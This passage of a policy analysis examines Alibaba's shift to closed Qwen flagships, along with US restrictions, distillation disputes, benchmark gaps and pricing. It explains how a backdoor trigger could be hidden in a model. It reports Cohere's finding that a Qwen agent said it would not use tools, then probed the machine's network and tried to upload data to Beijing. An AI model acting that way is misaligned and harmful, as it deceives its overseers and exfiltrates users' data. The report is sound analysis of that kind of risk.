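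The timing of the August release fits a response to Kimi K3 just as well as it fits some people's view that Beijing encouraged it. Alibaba may even have wanted to publish before any controls arrived.

State influence is more plausible for Qwen4-Max, which went on sale a month after the draft and is large enough to fall under it. But the closure itself is weak evidence of state influence, because Alibaba had kept four of its five previous Max models closed, all before the reported talks began. Suppose someone thought there was a 20 per cent chance that officials had told Alibaba to withhold Qwen4-Max. If there was a four-in-five chance that Alibaba would have withheld it without being told, learning that it did so should raise that estimate only to about 24 per cent.

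The draft rules could have influenced Alibaba even without a government order. Publishing the weights now requires registration, while selling Qwen4-Max through an API does not, and the final rules could be stricter than the draft. A company that already preferred to sell the model might well wait to publish the weights. But DeepSeek and MiniMax faced the same uncertainty in October and, according to the state-linked account, registered their open releases within a week.

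## What the shift does to the American debate on open weights

When Alibaba began withholding its large models, Americans were already arguing over the ones it had published. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House of Representatives' China committee, wants no federal body to use a Chinese model. Nathan Lambert opposes banning Chinese open models and also wants American organisations to build open models good enough to replace them.

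### What governments have restricted

American states moved against DeepSeek soon after its R1 model became famous in January 2025. The executive branch led the response in Texas, New York and Virginia, while lawmakers in Georgia and Kansas introduced bills to keep DeepSeek and other Chinese models off state devices, according to Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025). Virginia's order also barred contractors from using DeepSeek on state equipment, and everyone from using it over the state's wireless networks. Such rules work much better against an app, which has to contact its owner's servers, than against weights, which people can copy, rename and run offline.

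Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI From Their Systems* (2026) reports that the Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and to remove any they had. The order, dated 24 July 2026 and published on 20 October, relies on a 2018 law about the security of federal supply chains and allows agencies to ask for exceptions. It does not apply to national security systems, and Udinmwen's *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems* (2026) notes that it does not affect private computers or personal use.

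The order also covers other companies' products developed using DeepSeek's technology, but it does not name Alibaba. A civilian agency would apparently have to delete DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, DeepSeek's adaptation of a Qwen model, but could keep the original.

The website of the Federal Register, the US government's daily list of new and proposed regulations, offered a Qwen search tool for browsing public comments. The tool disappeared on 16 September, at about the time people began posting about it on social media, according to AsiaOne's *US government website used AI search tool from China* (2026). The National Archives, which runs the site, did not respond to questions.

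Moolenaar said that using a Chinese model "only makes the federal government more dependent" on Chinese AI. Daniel Castro, who heads the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, called the search tool "one of the most insane things I've ever seen". But the comments were already public, and Anupam Chander, a law professor at Georgetown, saw no immediate cybersecurity risk. He said that depended, however, on how Alibaba had trained the model. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, said the risk depended on whether American data had left government systems for computers that Alibaba controlled.

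By Warner's standard, Alibaba's closures strengthen the case for restriction, because an agency can run an open Qwen model entirely inside its own network but has to send its data to Alibaba or a reseller to use Qwen4-Max. Moolenaar's point about dependence has also been a little stronger since April, when users of the largest open Qwen model found they could not download its successor. But an agency that already had a Qwen model would have kept it.

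In April the House committees on China and homeland security also asked a private company, Airbnb, for details of how it uses Qwen, as part of an investigation into the risks of building Chinese AI into services that Americans use. Neither committee can forbid a company's choice of supplier by letter, but the request could still make other companies' lawyers nervous.

### Hidden behaviour and secret training data

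A developer could plant a backdoor in a model by training it to behave normally except when it meets a particular trigger. For example, a coding model might usually write safe programs but leave a security hole whenever the request mentions a certain company. Testers who never used the trigger would see nothing wrong, and they couldn't find the backdoor simply by reading the weights, which are billions of numbers. With the training data, an inspector could at least search for examples that taught the bad behaviour.

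When Qwen3 was new, Willison, in *What people get wrong about the leading Chinese open models*, blamed secrecy about training data for many companies' refusal to use Qwen or DeepSeek. He quoted Lambert's claim that people "vastly underestimate" how many companies cannot use these models because they come from China, even on their own servers. Willison's argument is sound, but it applies to most American models too. OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss without its training data, and nobody outside Anthropic can inspect Claude's training data. The argument therefore supports restricting Chinese models only if there is more reason to distrust their developers, or the government those developers answer to.

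Companies that run Chinese models themselves have usually relied on a simpler safeguard, which is that a language model only writes text and so cannot send anything to its maker by itself. But an AI agent is a model connected to software that carries out the commands the model writes. If that software can reach the internet, so can the model.

### Cohere's test of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next

In October, Cohere's engineers saw an open Qwen model try to upload data to an Alibaba Cloud storage account in Beijing. They were running Qwen3.8-Flash-Next through CTI-REALM, a Microsoft test for agents that do a security analyst's job, and had asked it to write a rule for detecting malicious downloads. Constantin (2026) reports in *Cohere says Alibaba’s Qwen3.8 tried to upload a file to Beijing* that the model first wrote in its reasoning that it would not use any tools. It then listed the files in a temporary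 folder, checked which file-transfer programs the machine had and read its network settings. Finally, it tried to upload a short test string to the storage account and checked whether the upload had worked.

The upload failed because the test machine had no outside connection. When Cohere ran the same prompt again, the model wrote an ordinary detection rule. AsiaOne's *Alibaba AI model secretly tried to reach Beijing server in test* (2026) reports that, according to Cohere, this behaviour occurred in fewer than one in 100,000 actions, but a service handling 10 million agent actions a week could still see up to 100 such attempts.

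An ordinary customer would probably never find behaviour this rare before deploying the model. If it occurs once in 100,000 actions, a company that tested 10,000 would have about a one in ten chance of seeing it, and would need to test about 300,000 to have a 95 per cent chance. So a buyer can learn very little about this kind of fault from a clean result after a few days of testing, whichever country the model comes from.

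To find what had set off the upload, Cohere had the model complete the beginning of a network command hundreds of times, a method called prefilling. In 23 to 36 per cent of completions, the command pointed to an internal address from which cloud servers collect temporary access keys. When Cohere added the option that saves a download to disk, the share of completions containing a web address rose from 4 to 92 per cent, and the share with an address on Cohere's watchlist rose from 0.5 to 23 per cent.

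Critics objected that prefilling steers a model towards the behaviour and does not measure how often the model would do it unprompted. The jump from 4 to 92 per cent supports their objection, as Bot Mutiny's *Cohere Says Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Model Tried to Upload a File* (2026) points out. The percentages therefore help to find the trigger but cannot be used to estimate risk. The criticism does not apply to the original upload attempt, which Cohere says happened without prefilling.

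Qwen's attempt to send a file to Beijing has a plausible innocent explanation. Developers train agents in thousands of simulated work settings and reward them for finishing tasks. If Alibaba's simulations regularly saved files to Alibaba's own cloud, the model could have learned to save files there, as Сизов explains in *ШІ модель Qwen від Alibaba намагалася надіслати файл до Пекіна з Канади* (2026). Ivan Zhang, a co-founder of Cohere, said that his company's own models had also picked up strange behaviours in training. An initially sceptical outsider reviewed the records Cohere published and found strong evidence that Qwen can invent suspicious web addresses, but none that Alibaba had planted a backdoor.

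Alibaba had not publicly answered by 27 October. It had not replied to questions from VentureBeat and The Register, according to KIberblick's *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* (2026), a German report that put the model's downloads at more than three million. When Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max three weeks later, it said it had removed training data that would improve the model's skill at cyberattacks and added training to reduce chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Stan presents these changes as following scrutiny of earlier Qwen models. The changes do not address an agent that uploads files without permission, so they are not much of a reply to Cohere.

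Cohere sells its own models to governments as a safer choice and would gain if officials grew more suspicious of free Chinese ones. Cohere's *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model* warns against assuming that data can't leave the building if the model runs on a customer's own servers. Its evidence justifies that warning but not a ban on Chinese models, and Zhang said he was not asking for full regulation. He wants companies to treat an open model like any other program from the internet, which means giving an agent only the files and network connections it needs.

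Cohere could test Flash-Next on a sealed machine, and outsiders could try to repeat the result, because Alibaba had published the weights. Nobody outside Alibaba can do the same with Qwen4-Max. Closing a flagship therefore makes hidden behaviour harder to investigate and gives people who distrust Alibaba a better reason to avoid the closed model than the open one.

### The dispute over copying

American officials and companies also accuse Alibaba of building Qwen partly by copying American models. In a letter of 10 June to the leaders of the Senate banking committee, Anthropic described what it called the largest known distillation attack on its models. ChinaTechNews' *Alibaba Faces Allegations of Stealing AI Capabilities from Anthropic* (2026) reports that operators linked to Alibaba exchanged about 28.8 million messages with Claude between 22 April and 5 June, through roughly 25,000 fraudulent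 accounts. That averages about 26 messages per account per day, no more than a busy programmer might exchange, which may be why the operators needed so many accounts.

In September the FBI accused Alibaba of "malicious" copying, and a Chinese embassy spokesperson called such allegations unfounded. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* reports that the National Security Agency and other bodies issued an advisory on 8 September. The article also notes that neither the government's accusations nor Anthropic's figures measure how much Chinese AI as a whole owes to distillation.

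Experts disagree about how much the copying helps. Lambert and Brand said in July that Chinese developers do trick Claude and GPT into revealing their step-by-step reasoning. The developers then train their own models to reproduce these worked examples, which helps the models start learning a new kind of task. Lambert thinks this matters less than it used to, because most of the later improvement comes from reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts.

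Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, thinks distillation matters more now because developers can use a strong American model to grade the attempts their own model makes during training. Lambert replied that a large training run involves tens of millions of attempts, so using a model like Anthropic's Fable 5 to grade them all would be extremely expensive and probably too slow. A purpose-built grader might work just as well.

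Anthropic's figures are large enough to fit either view. If an agent's task takes 30 exchanges, 28.8 million exchanges would yield 960,000 complete worked examples, and Lambert said that a million such examples would once have brought a model much closer to the best. If one exchange is enough to grade one attempt, 28.8 million would cover most of a run of 20 to 40 million attempts, the size Lambert recalled for a recent model from Thinking Machines. So the figures don't rule out Thompson's version, but Lambert's points about speed and purpose-built graders still count against it.

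Alibaba's April models could not have benefited from this particular campaign, which began on the day Alibaba published Qwen3.6-27B, after the other 3.6 models were out. Alibaba could have used the material for Qwen3.7 and Qwen3.8, which came later.

A ban on open Qwen models would do little to stop distillation, because Alibaba would still have Claude's answers and could still sell a model trained on them. Anthropic can respond more directly by checking who opens accounts, and Congress could punish the copying itself. The accusation is a better argument against publishing such a model, because publication gives everyone whatever Alibaba took from Claude. Closing the flagships weakens that argument for restricting open Qwen models, but it may also leave Anthropic facing a stronger paid competitor.

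Thompson would forbid American AI companies from banning distillation in their terms of service, so that other American developers could distill their models too, although his analysis might suggest the opposite policy. Lambert likes the proposal but worries that politicians will remember only the claim that copying has become more important.

### Why nobody can recall a released model

The developer of a closed model can watch how people use it, block a dangerous request, suspend an account and withdraw the model. The developer can do none of this once users have the weights, and users can fine-tune the model to stop it refusing dangerous requests. If a model turns out to be good at helping someone attack a hospital's computers, the developer can do nothing about the copies already in circulation.

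The Commerce Department gave an unusually clear example of control over a closed model in June 2026, when it ordered Anthropic to stop providing Mythos and Fable 5 to anyone outside the United States. Under American export rules, the order also applied to foreign nationals inside the country, including those on Anthropic's own staff. Gordon (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI* that Anthropic announced the order on 12 June and suspended both models for all users. Paul Triolo, a technology policy consultant, said no government had previously ordered a developer to restrict a particular model by nationality.

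The suspension of Fable 5 probably lasted less than six weeks. In the week of 20 July, Lambert was discussing the cost and speed of Fable's API as if customers could use it normally. This evidence is indirect and does not show when Mythos came back or whether foreign customers regained access as early as Americans did.

Both sides of the debate can cite this episode. People worried about dangerous models can argue for keeping weights under one company's control, since the government could not have done the same with Kimi K3. A bank in Seoul or Frankfurt that had built its systems on Fable 5 can point out that a foreign government can shut those systems down over a weekend. The table shows how Alibaba's choice affects the same concerns for an American user.

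| Concern | Downloaded Qwen model | Qwen model sold only as a service |
|---|---|---|
| Data reaching Alibaba | Only if the software around the model can connect to the internet | Every request, unless a reseller runs the model |
| Testing for hidden behaviour | Outsiders can use a sealed machine | Outsiders can test only the service |
| Stopping a dangerous user | Nobody can withdraw the model | Alibaba can close the account |
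| Losing access | Existing copies keep working | Alibaba can stop serving the model |

The safety argument for restricting Qwen becomes slightly weaker when Alibaba closes a flagship, because there is one fewer powerful model that nobody can recall. But the danger falls only a little, since an attacker who cannot download Qwen4-Max can still download Kimi K3, or Qwen3.8-Max from August. And Alibaba holds the power to suspend users of a closed Qwen model, and Washington cannot give it orders as it did Anthropic.

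The danger a release adds also depends on what people could already do without it. In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the Commerce Department, used this test of "marginal" risk and advised the government to monitor open weights but not restrict them. Its reasoning still works for a 27B model that is weaker than several others already online, but would work much less well for the first open model with abilities like those of Mythos. The test is therefore a reason to judge each large release separately, whatever country it comes from.

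### The argument for leaving Chinese models alone

Lambert thinks one of the best arguments against a ban is that it would hurt American defenders without affecting attackers elsewhere. Criminals in other countries would keep using the latest Chinese models as they improved, while law-abiding American companies would have to give them up.

He made this argument while he and Brand were discussing the attempted break-in that Hugging Face had to analyse with Z.ai's GLM because GPT and Claude refused. Brand called it a horrible situation for an American company.

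The case is good evidence that a ban could do harm, but it does not show that defenders will always need a Chinese model, because American companies could give trusted defenders versions of their models with fewer filters. Anthropic already did something similar with Mythos, which institutions in about 15 countries used to look for weaknesses in software through a programme called Project Glasswing. However, a hospital or small company under attack may not have time to apply for access, and an open model already on its computers needs no approval.

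American open models could also have done this work if they were good enough. OpenAI and Nvidia had published large ones by July. Brand did not say whether Hugging Face tried them, so the case is clearer evidence of a problem with closed models than of a need for Chinese open ones.

Lambert expected any ban to be informal. The government might threaten legal action without explaining exactly which uses were illegal, and companies would drop Chinese models to be safe. A large company whose lawyers had read the letter to Airbnb might stop using Qwen, while a programmer with a copy at home would probably carry on. Without a formal rule, the ban would also be hard to challenge in court.

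Cost is another reason not to restrict the models. In June, DeepSeek's V4 Pro cost $3.48 per million tokens of output, compared with $50 for Fable 5. DeepSeek estimated the model was three to six months behind the best ones. A company that sorts customer complaints could reasonably accept an older level of ability for about a fourteenth of the price.

Alibaba's closures make this position less valuable for people who want the largest Qwen models, since permission to download a model is no use if the developer doesn't publish it. A closed Qwen model can also refuse a defender's request, as GPT and Claude did. But Hugging Face used GLM, which Z.ai still publishes, and Alibaba has kept most of its small models available. Lambert's argument about defenders therefore still largely holds, though it would be much weaker if Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek all closed their flagships too.

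Alibaba also missed an opportunity in June because of the closures. On the Monday after Anthropic suspended its models, Z.ai's shares rose by more than 30 per cent in Hong Kong. Z.ai had released GLM-5.2 as an open model and told its followers that frontier AI should not be subject to withdrawal "by a handful of rules". Alibaba could not honestly have offered foreign customers the same protection, because its newest large models were all closed. Access to Qwen3.7-Max depended on Alibaba and Beijing, much as access to Fable 5 depended on Anthropic and Washington.

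### The case for American open models

Lambert launched the ATOM Project, short for American Truly Open Models, in August 2025, eight months before Alibaba closed its spring flagships. He argued that China had taken the lead in open models and that the United States needed to regain it, because researchers and start-ups build on whatever they can download. The project called for at least one American laboratory with 10,000 or more advanced processors, devoted to models that anyone could use and study. Its supporters can now cite the closing of Qwen's flagships as a reason not to rely on a foreign company's generosity.

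Alibaba's closures strengthen this case more than the other two. AI Singapore still appears to be using Alibaba's February flagship, nine months after its release, and an American project could end up in the same position. The secrecy of training data also strengthens the case. Customers of another American model with secret data would still have to trust the company that made it. An American laboratory that published its data as well as its weights, as the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) in Seattle does with its OLMo models, would largely meet Willison's objection.

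The licensing part of Lambert's early case is out of date. When Qwen3 was new, he complained that the leading Western alternatives, Llama and Gemma, had restrictive licences that company IT departments might reject. Gemma 4 and gpt-oss now use Apache 2.0, while Alibaba's licences for its large models have become stricter, so the licensing advantage has partly reversed.

The American government has endorsed open models and funded them modestly. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan encouraged them in July 2025, and the following month the National Science Foundation committed $75 million, alongside $77 million from Nvidia, to open models for science at Ai2. Private investment has been larger. Reflection AI raised $2 billion in October 2025, in a round led by Nvidia, to build open models in the United States. By July 2026 Thinking Machines had released its first model, and two smaller companies,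 Poolside and Arcee, were publishing models too.

The public money is small next to the ATOM Project's goal. At $3 an hour each, 10,000 processors cost about $263 million a year, before salaries and data. If spread over five years, Ai2's $152 million comes to about $30 million a year, which would rent fewer than 1,200 processors even if Ai2 spent it all on them. American laboratories may also need more money than Chinese ones to get the same result. Lambert has come to suspect that Chinese developers use capital more efficiently, though he was not sure why. He gave the hypothetical example of a future model that might cost Anthropic $10 billion and Moonshot $4 billion.

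### Whether American open models need a subsidy

Sceptics can reply that Alibaba's retreat shows American developers will close their best models too. Alibaba is rich and has a large cloud business, yet it usually prefers to sell its best model without publishing the weights. A young American company with less money and no cloud business would have even more reason to withhold them. On this view, large open models will disappear as soon as they are good enough to sell unless someone funds them permanently.

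Alibaba's record supports only part of this. It shows that a company may earn, or at least expect to earn, more from a closed flagship, but not that an open one has to lose money. Licence fees like those Alibaba can charge for Qwen3.8-Max could cover much of the cost of training. Nvidia can pay for its open models by selling chips, and Thinking Machines can pay for its own by selling fine-tuning. This is a subsidy of a kind, but it doesn't need to come from the government.

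The reply is much stronger for a large model with public training data and a licence that lets anyone host it for free. Researchers and public projects most want those terms, which leave the developer few ways to earn its money back. Nvidia comes closest to offering them, but it could lose interest if its customers or profits changed. A government that wants such a model to exist for a decade will probably have to pay for some of it.

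Any public money should come with an obligation to publish the model's weights. Otherwise a company could take the grant, train a good model and then sell it as a closed service, as Alibaba did without a grant. The obligation could cover a fixed number of future models, with an exception for any found to be dangerous in testing. The company should not decide alone what counts as dangerous, because it would have a financial interest in the answer.

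The cheapest gap to fill is the one Alibaba has left since March in models below 10B parameters. Lambert has been pressing Nvidia to make small models in Qwen's style, and said Gemma was the only American family offering them. On the same assumptions as the estimate for Sea-Lion, training a 4B model on 36 trillion tokens takes about 600,000 processor-hours and costs $1.8 million. Failed experiments, staff and data could easily bring the total to several times that, but even the existing grant to Ai2 could pay for a new set of small models every year.

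## What the shift means for competition between the United States and China

Many Americans who want better open models at home believe open weights have given China an advantage abroad. If they are right, Alibaba gave up part of that advantage when it closed its flagships. Thorbecke took this view in her Taipei Times column, writing that free Chinese models weakened the lead American companies were trying to build by spending heavily on data centres.

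Alibaba may instead have closed its flagships because they had become good enough to sell. This fits ChinaTalk's argument that developers will give models away while they trail and charge once customers will pay. If that is why Alibaba closed them, it should be able to sell Qwen4-Max abroad at a good price, in competition with American models. If the closing was a retreat, people abroad will probably move from Qwen to other open models.

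### The "Two Loops" argument

*Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) gives the most detailed account of how openness might help China. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, published the paper on 23 March. Luong wrote that China had "opted to go all in" on open AI, but that description looked too simple once Alibaba launched Qwen3.6-Plus ten days after the paper came out.

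In Luong's first loop, a developer publishes a model, and other people download it, adapt it and publish their versions. Chinese developers build on one another's work, so their next models improve and more people download those. In the second loop, companies use cheap models in factories, warehouses and robots, and collect data there that nobody could gather from the web. The data improve the models, which can then do harder jobs.

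Small models connect the two loops. A camera that checks parts on a production line needs a small model trained for that job, and a company can cheaply build that model from an open one. Luong cites Nvidia researchers who estimate that small models cost 10 to 30 times less to run than the largest ones. American export controls mainly restrict the chips used to train very large models, so Luong thinks they do little to slow the second loop.

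Qwen's many downloads and derivatives are good evidence for the first step, from open release to wide use. But one of Luong's figures is probably too high. She repeats an estimate from a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz that 80 per cent of American start-ups build on Chinese models. Thorbecke reports the estimate as about 80 per cent of the companies that pitch to the firm and use open models, a much smaller group. If a quarter of start-ups used open models, for example, only 20 per cent of all start-ups would be using Chinese ones.

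### What Alibaba learns from private users

The argument that wider use leads to better models is weaker. A company that runs Qwen on its own servers sends nothing back to Alibaba. Suppose 1,000 companies run the 27B model privately, and it fails at 50 tasks a day at each one. Those 50,000 daily failures would be very useful for training the next version, but Alibaba sees only those that someone reports.

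| How a customer uses Qwen | What Alibaba can learn |
|---|---|
| Runs downloaded weights privately | Almost nothing |
| Publishes an adapted model | The new weights, and the method if the author describes it |
| Reports a fault or publishes test results | That fault or those results |
| Uses Alibaba's API or apps | Requests, answers and failures, as far as contracts and the law allow |

Alibaba can learn from the work that others publish using Qwen. ByteDance built a model that describes videos from a 7B Qwen model, and Luong found that ByteDance's model was the most downloaded on Hugging Face in late 2025. Alibaba could use it to label videos for its own training, though Luong does not report that it has. Outside programmers also write software that makes Qwen run better, as they did for the design behind Qwen4.

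A developer's competitors can learn from published weights too. Luong cites reports that Meta planned to close its next flagship partly because it feared that DeepSeek and other Chinese developers had used Llama to catch up. If that fear was justified, the first loop helped Chinese AI and hurt Meta. Alibaba may have had the same worry about its own competitors.

Industrial data face a similar obstacle. In Luong's main example, a factory in Guangdong used camera data to improve its quality checks, which cut repairs by 20 per cent and saved more than RMB1 million (about $140,000) a year. The factory benefits, but the data do not automatically reach whoever made the base model. Luong acknowledges that Chinese law limits the sharing of personal data, and quotes Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai, who called China's good data "fragmented and scattered".

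Robotics fits the argument better, because some Chinese robot makers, including AgiBot and Fourier, have released training data for anyone to use. The Shanghai AI Laboratory also built a robot-control model on a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters. In robotics, an open model and open data can plausibly improve each other.

Closing a flagship does little harm to the second loop, since factories and robots mostly need small models, which Alibaba still publishes. It harms the first loop more, because other developers can no longer study or adapt Alibaba's best models, though they still have large models from Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek. Alibaba may also learn more from customers who switch from downloaded weights to its API.

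### How far behind the best Chinese models are

Estimates of the gap between Chinese and American models vary widely, partly because people measure different things. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many tests into a Capabilities Index. On that index, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of 7 months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. In a separate comparison from May 2026, Epoch AI put the best open-weight models 4 months and 8 points behind the best closed ones.

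A four-month lag and an 8-point gap can both be right, even though Epoch AI found that the leading score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, a rate at which 8 points would take nearly seven months. Suppose an open model scores 150 today, a level the leader reached four months ago, and the leader has since jumped to 158. The lag is four months, though the open model might need seven to gain those 8 points. A sudden American advance therefore widens the gap in points before it widens the gap in months.

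The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has found a larger gap. In May it estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading American models. Two of its nine tests had questions that developers could not have trained on, so models tuned for well-known benchmarks may score lower in its evaluation than in others. In July CAISI (2026) judged that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 had probably been the best open-weight model when it came out but was still behind the American leaders.

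Kimi K3 made the gap look much smaller that month. Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) reported that it had "all but erased" the American lead. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, wrote that China had caught up, according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.* scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* found that Kimi K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 tests Moonshot published, but beat Fable 5 on only 12. It did worse at cyberattacks. In a simulated attack on a company, it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, while the best American models completed 28.5, according to UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

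By November the American lead was clear again. Artificial Analysis gave Qwen4-Max 43 points on its general index, three fewer than Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to TecStudio's *Qwen4-Max fica 3 pontos atrás do Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026). Schock (2026) reported in *Qwen4-Max* that the best Western models scored between 60 and 65. Kimi K3 had ranked third on the firm's index in July, but American companies had released several stronger models since then. The gap therefore depends heavily on when it is measured, and it is usually smallest just after a big Chinese release.

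Percentage gaps can make the race look closer than it is. Bloomberg Intelligence, a research firm, put the gap at 6 per cent in June, down from an average of 10 to 15 per cent over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, gave a figure of about 3 per cent. If one model gets 95 of 100 questions right and another gets 92, the gap is about 3 per cent, but the second model makes 60 per cent more mistakes. On Artificial Analysis's harder index, Qwen4-Max scored about a third below the top score.

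The gap may also depend on what Chinese developers can obtain from the United States. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) separates the abilities China develops with its own chips, people and data from those it gets through smuggled chips, distillation and other American sources. tilmanr and Schaeffer think distillation deserves the most attention because it may matter a lot and is relatively easy to stop. In *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) warned in late November that a crackdown on distillation, together with chip controls, could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind.

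### How good Qwen4-Max is

Alibaba's own results for Qwen4-Max are mixed. It scored 75.7 on the software engineering test DeepSWE 1.1, slightly ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 at 74.2 and far ahead of Qwen3.8-Max, which scored 56.6 in August. But on the command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 4.0 it scored 48.5, well behind Opus 5.5 at 59.6 and even further behind Kimi K3.1, as Stan reported. Based on these scores, developers might choose it for fixing bugs but have little reason to choose it for an agent that runs a server.

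Qwen4-Max also did well on Code Arena, a test that Alibaba does not run, in which people vote between the work of different models. It came sixth for building web pages (一水, 2026, *Qwen4-Max首批实测，能力第一梯队成本暴砍67%*), with a score of 1,750, one place behind GPT-6 Astra and one ahead of Claude Fable 5.1. But web pages are easy to judge by eye, and a model that makes attractive ones may be less reliable at work whose mistakes are hidden.

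These results support a modest version of the second reading. Qwen4-Max is good enough for many paying customers, but it is not as good as the best American model and may not be the best Chinese one. Alibaba was able to close a flagship without first matching the leading models.

### Use outside China

Chinese models have a much smaller share of chatbot visits than of downloads. RAND, an American research institute, estimated that the Chinese share of global use rose from 3 to 13 per cent in two months of 2025, after DeepSeek's R1 became famous, but the increase did not last. In August, Chinese models received 7 per cent of visits to the leading American and Chinese chatbot sites, according to a RAND estimate that Luong cites. In December, ChatGPT had 5.7 billion visits and DeepSeek 451 million, according to a Chinese ranking firm that Luong also cites.

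Website visits are a poor measure of Qwen's reach, because most people who use an open model never go to its maker's site. A traveller who uses Airbnb's customer service bot may be using Qwen, but the visit counts for Airbnb. OpenRouter's figures cover a different group, mostly programmers. *The best Chinese LLMs offer*, an essay from around the end of 2025, put Chinese models' combined share there at 19 per cent. By the following summer, the six most popular models on OpenRouter were all Chinese. So Chinese models gained ground quickly among programmers who choose a model by price and ability, even as Alibaba was closing its flagships.

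None of those six came from Alibaba. That fits the first reading for Alibaba, since other Chinese developers were winning these users. But Qwen was already behind DeepSeek and Xiaomi on OpenRouter in January, so this does not show that closing the flagship models caused the loss. It also does not show that China as a whole lost anything.

### Revenue and price

Chinese developers that publish their weights have still increased their sales. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K2.6 in April 2026. Its annual recurring revenue rose from about $200 million that month to $300 million in June, according to Bloomberg figures that NDTV reported. CAISI notes that Z.ai's revenue had doubled every year since 2022, reaching $105 million in 2025. By July investors valued Z.ai at $65 billion, or about 620 times its 2025 revenue, so they were paying almost entirely for sales they expected later.

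Alibaba's model and application services were much larger by August, at about $2.4 billion a year. But the company doesn't separate sales in China from sales abroad, so outsiders can't tell whether many foreign customers are buying the closed flagships.

Prices are a more direct test of whether closing is a sign of strength. The table combines each model's input and output prices into one figure, assuming three input tokens for every output token, as Artificial Analysis does.

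| Model | Weights | Date | Combined price per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | Open | January 2026 | $1.20 |
| GPT-5.2 | Closed | January 2026 | $4.81 |
| Kimi K3 | Open | July 2026 | $6.00 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | Open | August 2026 | $3.00 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Closed | November 2026 | $8.00 |
| Qwen4-Max | Closed | November 2026 | $2.25 |

In January, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 matched GPT-5.2's score on the index at a quarter of the price. In November, Qwen4-Max scored 15 points less than Opus 5.5 and cost a little more than a quarter as much, based on the Opus 5.5 price given in *Claude Opus 5.5 Tops AI Index With Score of 58* (Blake, 2026). A customer who buys the closed Qwen gets roughly the discount that Moonshot offered in January, but not equal quality.

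Moonshot charged five times as much for Kimi K3 as for K2.5, although it published the weights of both. Some of the increase must reflect the cost of running a larger model. Still, Alibaba closed its flagship models without raising prices, which, alongside Moonshot's increase, is the opposite of what one would expect if developers closed their models mainly to charge more.

Prices per token can mislead, because some models use many more tokens than others. Artificial Analysis spent about 67 per cent less to run its tests on Qwen4-Max than on Qwen3.8-Max. The price per token fell by only 25 per cent, so most of the saving came from shorter answers and perhaps from a deeper discount on repeated input. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* notes that Qwen3.8-Max generated more tokens than its rivals, which offset part of the saving from its low price per token.

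The size of China's price advantage also depends on which American model one compares. *Red Lines* (Center for a New American Security, 2026) found Chinese models up to 17 times cheaper than American ones on platforms such as OpenRouter. But American companies can evidently compete on price when they choose to. When CAISI compared DeepSeek V4 with GPT-5.4 mini, a small, cheap closed model from OpenAI, it found a much smaller gap. DeepSeek was cheaper on five of seven tests, and the results ranged from 53 per cent cheaper to 41 per cent more expensive.

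### Who gains if the flagships stay closed

Alibaba's decision gives American companies with closed models only limited relief from competition, because Qwen4-Max still costs less than their models. Thorbecke asked how OpenAI could justify a valuation of $852 billion while Chinese rivals gave away models that were nearly as good. A cheap API puts much the same pressure on OpenAI's prices as free weights do, at least among customers willing to buy from Alibaba.

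Whether Alibaba publishes a flagship's weights matters to customers who would never send it their data. With the weights, an American hosting company can license the model and run it in Ohio for a bank, for example. Without them, that bank has one fewer alternative to Claude or GPT. Open weights also keep prices down. Alibaba could raise the price of Qwen4-Max next year, but a host that already runs Qwen3.8-Max can keep selling it cheaply, subject to the licence.

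For now, other Chinese developers are the most likely to benefit. Counterpoint Research's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 shockwave* (2026) concluded in July that no Western open model matched Kimi K3 or GLM-5.2. A customer who wants a large open model and cannot get the newest Qwen will therefore probably look at Moonshot or Z.ai before trying an American one. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts three leading American companies with dozens of strong Chinese ones. China's position abroad does not depend on any one of them, so Alibaba can close its flagship models without China losing that position.

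American developers of open models would gain most if Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek closed their flagships as well. Customers who needed the weights would then have only American models to choose from. Reflection's Beam and Nvidia's largest Nemotron would become much more attractive, even if they stayed a generation behind. Closed American companies would gain too, because they would face weaker open competition. As long as the other Chinese flagships stay open, neither group benefits much.

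Luong's spending figures suggest why closing all models would be risky for China. She cites estimates that Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google together invested at least $350 billion in 2025, while China's main cloud companies invested less than $40 billion, though another estimate put China's spending at $98 billion. The largest American model of 2025 in her table took 33 times as much computation to train as Qwen3-Max. If Chinese developers sold only closed models, they would lose the openness that most sets them apart and would compete with American companies on ability, trust and computing power, where they are weakest.

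### Countries that want to depend on neither power

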